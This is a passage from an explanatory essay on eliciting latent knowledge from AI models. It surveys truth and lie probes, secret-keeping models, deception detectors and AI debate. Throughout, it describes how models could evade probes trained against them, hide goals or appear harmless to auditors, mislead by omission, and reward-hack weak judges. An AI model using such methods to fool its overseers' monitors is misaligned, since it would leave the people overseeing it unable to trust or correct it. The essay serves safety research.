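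The main objection is that people may never need such a strong guarantee. Astral Codex Ten notes that many of the imagined failures seem bizarre, and that Christiano and colleagues admit this. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, these situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues write that optimists tend to believe one of two things. Some expect ELK to be easy, perhaps because reporters trained on easy questions will go on to answer hard ones honestly. Others expect it to be hard only for AI far more capable than people, and think that weaker systems, which people can still supervise, will help solve it first.

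Christiano and colleagues reply that both beliefs rest on hope, and that nobody they have spoken to would be content to leave the problem permanently unsolved while trusting AI with plans nobody understands. They add that searching for worst-case failures helps developers learn what to measure, even if no method survives the search.

The reply justifies the research, but it does not show that the failures are likely. That depends partly on which reporter is simpler for real models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* includes a hypothesis that would partly support both sides. Olah expected models to develop clearer and more recognisable concepts as they approach human ability, and then equally clear concepts that are alien to people. If so, there is a short translation from a model's concepts into human ones up to about human level, and training may well find it. Developers' good record with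 those models would then be a poor guide to later ones. Olah was extrapolating from much weaker networks, so this is a guess about where the danger starts.

The two sides also mean different things by reliability. A method that fails in one case in a thousand is excellent for someone who meets cases at random, but not for the vault's owner, whose system searches for plans that look good and can find the cases where the method fails.

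### A ladder of guarantees

Several guarantees lie between a readout that is right slightly more often than chance and one that is honest in every case. Each stronger guarantee needs a harder test.

| Guarantee | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than chance** | Ask questions with known answers and compare the score with guessing | How often the readout will be wrong in use |
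| **A known error rate on familiar cases** | Count the errors on a new random sample from the same source | Whether the rate holds for other kinds of case |
| **The same rate on unfamiliar cases** | Leave whole kinds of case out of training, then count the errors on them | Kinds of case that nobody thought to include or could label |
| **Reliability under selection** | Have a team or a program search for cases that fool the readout, and count how many it finds | What a stronger search would find |
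| **Worst-case honesty** | Make an argument that covers every model the training could produce, and have others try to break it | Whether its assumptions hold for the real model |

The lowest guarantees take little data to establish. If a readout answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is under 3%. If a readout makes 20 errors in 1,000 new cases, its error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Neither result shows whether a readout would work at a new hospital or on an undetectable fake.

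A readout can be tested on unfamiliar cases only if somebody knows the answers that the people who labelled the training data did not. Christiano and colleagues consider getting such cases from a human operator who runs the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then says what really happened. This method would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, which would get some of these cases wrong. The method would miss a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks for every trick that any person could think of, because that reporter would fail only when a system used a trick that no person understands.

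*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a training method meant to improve behaviour on such cases. Developers show a language model many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and then ask it to act as it would under an ideal evaluator. This could make the error rate hold up better on new cases, if the model correctly extrapolates from progressively better evaluators to a perfect one. But the model would still be predicting what an evaluator would approve of, so the method does not remove the human simulator.

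To test reliability under selection, Olah's team at OpenAI used an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The success rate in this game is more informative than a score on random cases because an opponent chose the problem. However, it only measures how well the tools work against alterations that a colleague could devise.

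No number of passed tests can establish that a model is honest in the worst case, although a single failure refutes it. ARC therefore structures its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder revises the method until one of them runs out of ideas. If the breaker runs out first, the result is an argument that nobody has yet refuted, and developers would still have to find out whether real networks fit its assumptions.

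### What selects against a readout

A user needs protection against selection when something in the situation favours cases that the readout gets wrong. Such selection has three main sources.

The planner that runs the vault selects in this way without anybody intending it. If the readout's verdict counts towards a plan's rating, the planner's search favours plans that get a good verdict, including those the readout wrongly approves.

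**Training on the readout.** Developers may want to penalise a model whenever a probe detects something bad. Suppose that the probe's score is *w* · *h*, where *h* is the model's activations and *w* is the direction the probe measures. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ(*w* · *h*)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can lower the score by no longer computing whatever the probe detects. It can also keep the computation and shift its activations along *w*, while the rest of the network compensates for the shift. This change costs nothing in accuracy, so training has no reason to avoid it, and afterwards the probe no longer works. The *Chris Olah* post quotes a warning that a model optimised to look good in an interpretability tool may end up fooling its developers. That is why such training could lead to worse readouts even though it is meant to produce better models.

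Discarding a model that fails an audit and training another is a weaker form of the same thing. Olah describes this as one of the main benefits of interpretability. Suppose the audit passes 5% of bad models and 95% of good ones. If half of all training runs produce a good model, 5% of the models that pass are bad. If only 1 run in 100 does, 84% of them are bad. The audit is equally accurate in both cases, so its value depends on how often training produces a good model.

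A model might come to pursue a goal of its own and understand that people will act on what they read in it. It would then have a reason to appear harmless, particularly when the stakes are high. This kind of selection is the hardest to test for, because the model could be readable in every test and unreadable in the one case that matters. Olah's case for audits assumed that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools. People agree least about whether this source of selection will arise, and the case for microscope AI depends on preventing it.

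### Does a predictor model the effects of being read?

Supporters of microscope AI argue that a model trained only to predict has no reason to mislead its readers, because its training score depends on how well it matches existing data and never on what people later find inside it or do as a result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls such a predictor myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not shape early predictions to make later ones easier. If this is right, a pure predictor has not been trained on the readout and has no aims that oppose it, as long as developers never use a readout to adjust or choose the model.

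One reply is that accurate prediction can involve predicting the effects of one's own predictions. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* raises this worry in a story about a forecasting system. For example, if a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the system announces that the bank is sound, it survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the harmless one.

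John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a system whose model of the world includes a predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but which does not identify that predictor as itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* shows how such a system can still produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a beach attracts 10,000 people when nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast keeps away half as many people as it predicts. The system first predicts 10,000. Its operators publish this and ask again, and with the first forecast now in its data, the system predicts 5,000. If they keep repeating this, the next predictions are 7,500, 6,250 and 6,875, and they settle near 6,667, the forecast that remains true when people know about it. The system never needs a concept of itself. The post adds that a detailed forecast could reveal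 this process to its readers, who could then avoid an outcome they did not want.

These examples concern published predictions. A model has less influence when someone reads its internals and publishes nothing, and data collected before anyone read the model are unaffected by the reading. But if developers train the next version on later data, those data may include decisions that people based on the previous version.

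In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that a capable predictor will forecast the effects of its own answers, but argue that this is harmless if training never rewards it for those effects. Their design uses a fixed set of training data, and developers may not use anything that happens after release to train the model or choose between its versions. When several forecasts would each come true once published, as with the bank, separate software chooses one by explicit rules that people can inspect.

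They prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training score, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument is that *R* is small because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that *C* is small because training does not reward harm. Nobody has yet fully specified the design this argument is about, so the bound has no measured value.

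The bound also differs from a guarantee of worst-case honesty. It allows a small probability of a dangerous predictor, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from systems that people build around the predictor. For example, a planner that searches thousands of plans could cause harm through a single error in the right place, whereas the bound concerns many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee does not require a full solution to ELK, and acknowledge that the predictor may hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

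Hubinger and colleagues question the first step of the argument. Training a model on prediction does not show that it has become a pure predictor, because models that work in quite different ways could all predict the training data well. Without knowing more about the model, people cannot safely rely on it in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues still think prediction is the easiest goal to train for, because it is so simple. They also look for uses that do not require latent knowledge, such as asking for the likely results of a research project a year after it starts and having people judge those results for themselves. They agree that using a predictor to choose plans directly would probably require access to its latent knowledge.

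Even if the predictor had no hidden aims, the reporter's problem would remain, because the human simulator arises from the way people train the reporter. Simpler readouts are open to a version of the same error. Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder with words for patterns they recognise, so a feature that tracks something unfamiliar may get the name of the nearest familiar thing. The label will seem right to everyone who shares the researchers' concepts.

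## How far can today's readouts be trusted where the answer is unknown?

Researchers can score a readout only on questions whose answers they know. They can check whether a probe places Paris in the right country, but not whether it is right about a pension reform's effects in 2056 or about a plan that nobody understands. Any estimate of its accuracy on such questions is therefore extrapolated from questions that people can already answer.

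The extrapolation can fail even if the unknown questions are no harder for the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe learns to predict its training labels, and people can label only statements they are sure about, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", but not a claim that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment. The true statements people can label also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected common belief would therefore score as well as one that detected truth, just as the human simulator matches the direct translator in training.

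Researchers get some evidence by testing readouts on questions whose answers they know but withhold. They may train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears in the question, or to use a fact that it denies knowing. They may also train a readout on easy questions and test it on hard ones. Such tests can show whether an error rate holds on unfamiliar cases, which is the middle of the ladder of guarantees, but they cannot include questions whose answers nobody knows.

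### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

1. Write each yes-or-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
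3. Train a probe to turn these activations into *p*⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and *p*⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true.
4. Choose the probe that makes the following sum as small as possible over all the questions:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

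The researchers used ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. Averaged over five language models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on labelled answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the text. This had little effect on most models, but one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The main result supports a known error rate on familiar cases, but that rate is high, at 29%. The evidence that the probe keeps working when a model's answers get worse comes from one model.

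The reasoning behind the method has a gap. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as truth or whether the question mentions a fruit, satisfies the training objective perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then *p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻) = *h* − *h* = 0. One of the two probabilities is also zero, so the whole sum is zero, the best possible score.

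The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word every time. In another test, the text introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes learned to report Alice's opinion. The activations still differed between positive and negative reviews, but they differed more between Alice's positive and negative opinions, and the method found whichever difference was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods without labels to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

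Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search to plain sentences and their negations. It scored between 50% and 57%, and the scoring method makes 50% the lowest possible result. In two of the three layers they examined, its probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 97% and negated ones 4%, although about half of each kind were true.

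Their probes trained on labels also failed. Accuracy was between 69% and 97% when the researchers tested on a subject left out of the training data, but between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated scientific facts, such as a statement that the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts only to between 53% and 60%.

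*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes how general this failure is. It proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and compares models of increasing ability. It counts a probe as successful if it beats chance, which is only the lowest guarantee on the ladder.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the choice of layer can also cause this failure. In a newer model with 8 billion parameters, probes on early layers ranked negated statements about cities almost exactly backwards, while probes on middle layers ranked them correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain their result, and the model itself may well have been the problem.

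### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a more direct test of latent knowledge. They trained 96 models, each on one of 12 kinds of question, to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the text and to make a particular mistake when the name Bob appeared. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 21 = 65.

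The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then applied the probes to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe might learn to predict the model's answer, and so repeat Bob's mistakes, or it might learn which answer is correct and report it even when the model gives the wrong one.

The probes mostly reported the correct answer. The researchers measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method for carrying knowledge from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79. The share of the gap that it recovered was therefore

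(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

or about three quarters. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it learned from the easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from every question, including Bob's hard ones. Learning from the questions people can't label was supposed to be its advantage.

This is the most encouraging result on probes as a source of latent knowledge, because the probe kept working in a context where the model's answers were wrong. It is evidence that probes can do better than chance on unfamiliar cases, but not that their error rate will stay the same. Performance fell as the cases changed, and the size of the fall varied. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on reviews but 40% on science questions, so someone facing a new subject would not know which figure to expect.

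The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on late layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. The researchers proposed using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well as it does at its best layer, and a user can find this layer with familiar questions alone. They found the rule useful in these models, but relying on it to select the right layer in a different model is a further extrapolation.

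Mallen and colleagues also argue that a probe can be useful even when it is no more accurate than other sources, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model's answers to yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time, a probe is also right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which people can check only on questions with known answers.

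Another approach detects unusual behaviour without finding the right answer. The researchers recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, and flagged cases where the pattern was very different. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It performed worst on question types where Bob's answers hardly differed from Alice's, which suggests that it was responding to the change in behaviour and not only to the name. Such a detector could alert the owner of a vault to a suspicious plan, but it would also flag plans that were unusual but safe.

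### From easy questions to hard ones

Studies define difficulty differently. Mallen and colleagues treated sums with larger numbers and questions about smaller cities as harder. Poulis and colleagues made questions harder by adding steps, which is closer to what a long-term forecast or a complex plan requires.

Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on statements that joined two facts. They failed on statements that required counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Even a probe trained on counting with two cities scored only 0.57 with five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained much of the answer, but the probe trained on the simpler task relied on the wrong features of those activations.

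The pattern was similar in arithmetic. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Probes trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three. Asking the model whether each statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, helped probes carry over from arithmetic to simple facts, but not to the harder tasks.

These results support a known error rate for probes on simple facts, but they are evidence against assuming the same rate on questions with more steps. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes could detect only linear patterns at the end of each statement. A larger model might represent truth more uniformly. Still, the results are a reason for caution about using a probe trained on facts to judge whether a plan with thousands of steps is safe.

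The evidence is more encouraging for ordinary factual questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained probes on seven standard question sets and applied them to open-ended text, where a model chooses what to assert. The probes still gave a useful signal of which claims were factual. They were broadly competitive with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies, though the comparison varied between models. The paper recommends them as a starting point when there are no labelled examples. This use is sensible because readers can look up the claims that a probe marks as doubtful.

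### When a probe detects something else

A probe can score almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind they had trained on. On two other sets of examples pooled together, the best probe scored 0.722. Another probe fell from 0.996 on the familiar kind of example to 0.571 on the pooled sets, only a little better than guessing.

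The fall came mostly from the harder of the two sets, where the replies themselves were honest or deceptive. In the training data and the easier set, the replies were identical and only the instruction to be honest or dishonest differed. The researchers suggest that larger models may make detection easier, since another team's probe scored 0.964 on the harder set with a 70-billion-parameter model.

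Truth probes can work well in some settings they weren't trained on. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained probes on plain statements and applied them to statements in a chat, with an AUROC of 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another. They caution that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which usually goes together with truth.

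von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from several of its usual companions. They instructed three models to play 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who places the Earth at the centre of the universe. They collected 8,916 answers, half factual and half in character, and tested whether probes could tell them apart.

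In the first version of the test, the factual answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. In a stricter version, the researchers placed both answers after the character's instructions. They also wrote questions where the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, the model is told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe is tested on "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on a 70-billion-parameter model.

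| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | False answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations, stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
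| The researchers' new mix of facts and instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The older probes had partly learned to detect obedience. Models normally obey an instruction to be honest, so obedience and truth go together in ordinary data. The probe trained on the most examples did worst on the last test, so a large training set did not help.

The new probe did much better because its training data included true answers that violated instructions and false answers that followed them. This is progress, and it supports the probe's reliability on several kinds of unfamiliar cases. But the researchers had already identified the confusions they trained it to avoid, and they expect others remain. In another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for confusions almost perfectly, then scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's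 instructions. The probe must have been tracking something that nobody had thought to test for.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a truth probe can fail even when the activations still contain the truth in a form that another probe could read. The practical lesson is that testers need cases where the possible targets disagree, such as when the true and obedient answers differ, to find out what a probe measures. Researchers can build these cases when they know the true answer. But if the rival target is what every expert believes, building one requires knowing something that the experts don't.

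A probe that reads a model correctly may also report the model's mistakes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes that many truth probes capture a model's own judgement, which can differ from the facts. It found that this signal predicted whether a model would take back a wrong answer. An auditor checking whether a model is being honest needs this signal of what the model itself judges to be true.

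### Models with a secret

A model that answers wrongly on cue follows a rule for when to be wrong. Researchers have also trained models to hide a particular piece of information, which is closer to what an auditor would face.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They tried to recover the word from the model's internals using sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into predictions of the next word. Both techniques were effective, and so were methods that used only the model's replies.

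Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods for uncovering a model's secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They tested three families of models, one of which wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A language model acting as auditor used each method to guess the secret. The best method in every setting needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret.

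The secrets in these studies were easy to verify once somebody had guessed them. An auditor who suspects that a model assumes its user is a woman can ask for a sentence in French, where grammatical endings reveal the assumption. Methods that recover such secrets are good for generating hypotheses. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that uses sparse autoencoders to locate a model's knowledge. The method found that knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. To trust this method without a check, a user would also need to know how often it reports knowledge that the model doesn't have.

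Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, measured how well detectors recognise a denial as false. They define a lie as a statement the model believes is false. Earlier tests used models trained to deny something, but such a model may have come to believe the denial, or learned the words as a reflex, and then there is no lie to detect. The researchers surveyed seven earlier families of these models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

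They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning mentions the secret, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and the answer denies it. They discarded examples without clear signs of the belief, and for some secrets they also confirmed that the belief affected behaviour on new tasks. The table compares three detectors on models told to lie and on models that learned to lie in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

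| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If an auditor starts with even odds that a model is honest, and the "Did you lie?" probe is right about 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers, a verdict of "honest" raises the auditor's confidence to 65%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors could plausibly be one useful tool among many in an audit, but that using them to support claims such as a 95% probability that a model lacks a certain goal is well out of reach. On the ladder, this probe counts as better than chance on unfamiliar cases, and the other two barely reach that level.

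Part of the loss came from the detectors' thresholds. The probe on the model's answer still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, which put it in the wrong place for these models. Correcting it would require labelled lies from the same model, which a real audit would lack. A badly set threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the code for setting the threshold in an earlier study, the share of lies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

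Encouragingly, they also found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models had been instructed to lie, so the trend may not hold for lies learned in training.

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. It also works only when models write out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

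Some newer readouts produce descriptions in ordinary language instead of a score. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two of them, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret activations. It proposes instead training a second personality within the model to report on the model's own state. These readouts can describe more than the one chosen property a probe measures, but they can also be wrong in more ways. If a description contains ten statements and each is independently right 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are right. Invented details read as smoothly as real ones, so testers would have to count unsupported statements as well as correct ones.

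### What counts as an example of deception?

All of these scores depend on the examples researchers label as deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has suitable examples of the behaviour that matters most, strategic deception, which they define as a system trying to create a false belief in someone to achieve something.

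Much misleading behaviour is simpler than that. A stick insect's shape misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs based on what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum, responding to a trigger without considering what Alice will believe. A detector that recognises this triggered behaviour might miss a bluff, and one that recognises bluffs might be right to ignore the triggered behaviour.

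Role-play makes labels uncertain too. In one widely used test, a model is told that it is an agent guarding secret documents and that the president has come to ask about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write instructions like these, it often guessed an AI researcher. It is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone or speaking false lines as an actor does.

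Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was sincere, and labelling it a lie would count a lie detector as wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

The researchers considered several ways around these problems. Testers could look for any statement a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. A model's written reasoning currently provides good labels, but a detector validated on it may catch only deception that the model spells out. Testers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to confirm that it took hold. Natural cases involve real actions, which are better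 evidence of belief than words, though they often have several possible explanations.

Beliefs are hard to establish in language models, partly because people usually infer them from actions and desires. If a hungry dog walks to a cupboard, its owner concludes that the dog thinks there is food inside. With a language model, people are unsure of the desires too, and its only actions in a conversation are the words it produces.

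Cooney and colleagues faced the same difficulty. To show that a model was lying, they had to show what it believed, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Their test could therefore include only lies they could already detect, in this case from the model's written reasoning. It left out lies with no readable trace, which are the ones an auditor would most need a detector to catch.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic deception. They allow that it may, especially if the same internal mechanism is active whenever a model deceives. But they say people need evidence before they take an expensive step, such as halting a model's release, based on a detector's output.

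Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably mislead people without stating anything false. If a model truthfully reports that no alarm went off but omits that it had switched the alarms off, a truth probe has no false statement to detect.

### Readouts under pressure

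The tests so far used cases that researchers had put together without trying to defeat a particular detector. Cooney and colleagues left out such attempts and regard them as an important next step. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to defeat its own readout, which is meant to reveal knowledge that a model withholds. The paper shows that training can produce a model on which the readout fails, and recommends using the readout as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks. The readout therefore fails a test of reliability under selection, at least against someone who can retrain the model.

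Ordinary error rates are already too high for the owner of a vault. After much tuning, the best probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on one of the most capable models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 at detecting lies the model had been instructed to tell. If a detector of harmful plans did equally well and missed 9% of them, with each miss independent of the others, it would have a 61% chance of missing at least one in a search that turned up only ten harmful plans.

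## Can an untestable claim be broken into testable parts?

No current readout is reliable enough for the owner of a vault, but people can also make the claims themselves easier to check. Nobody can yet observe a pension reform's effect on poverty in 2056. However, the forecast depends on smaller claims, and researchers could test some of these this year, such as how much more people save when their employers enrol them in a pension automatically.

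### Debate over the steps

Someone who believes a complicated claim can write out the argument for it so that others can check each step. This is slow, and small doubts add up. If an argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and a checker is 99% sure of each, the checker should be only 74% sure of the conclusion, assuming the doubts are independent.

Debate is a way to reduce the work of checking a claim. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second replies that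 a library behaves differently in the installed version. The judge then has to check only which version is installed, without reading the whole program.

Experiments with human judges have been fairly encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had already settled. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions two AI advisers argued opposite sides, and in others a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who started with the true answer gave it up about half the time when the single adviser argued for a false one.

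*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about their subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again did not help. The gain is large, but 57.6% is still a poor score on a question with two possible answers. Participants who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a user could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert.

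Debate is a weak check by the standards of the break-even formula. If judges are right 70% of the time about both true and false claims, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, compared with 16 for a typical scientific study.

With AI judges, the effect of debate depends on the models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had one model solve programming problems and logic puzzles, a second model agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points, on a score that gives equal weight to right and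 wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the formula, *f* fell while *s* hardly changed. This is the most useful improvement when a false claim could do great harm. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

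Debate can also help when a model is searching for answers that the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was rewarded for answers that were actually correct.

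The critic, too, could exploit the judge. In early trials its objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining complicated faults.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate is least useful when an argument is so long that neither side can locate the mistake in it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that a standard test has shown is not prime, but whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without finding the factors. If the dishonest debater makes an argument with 10,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

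Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they were studying. An honest argument can look much the same, because it may also be long and depend on every step. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or if it would still hold with several steps wrong.

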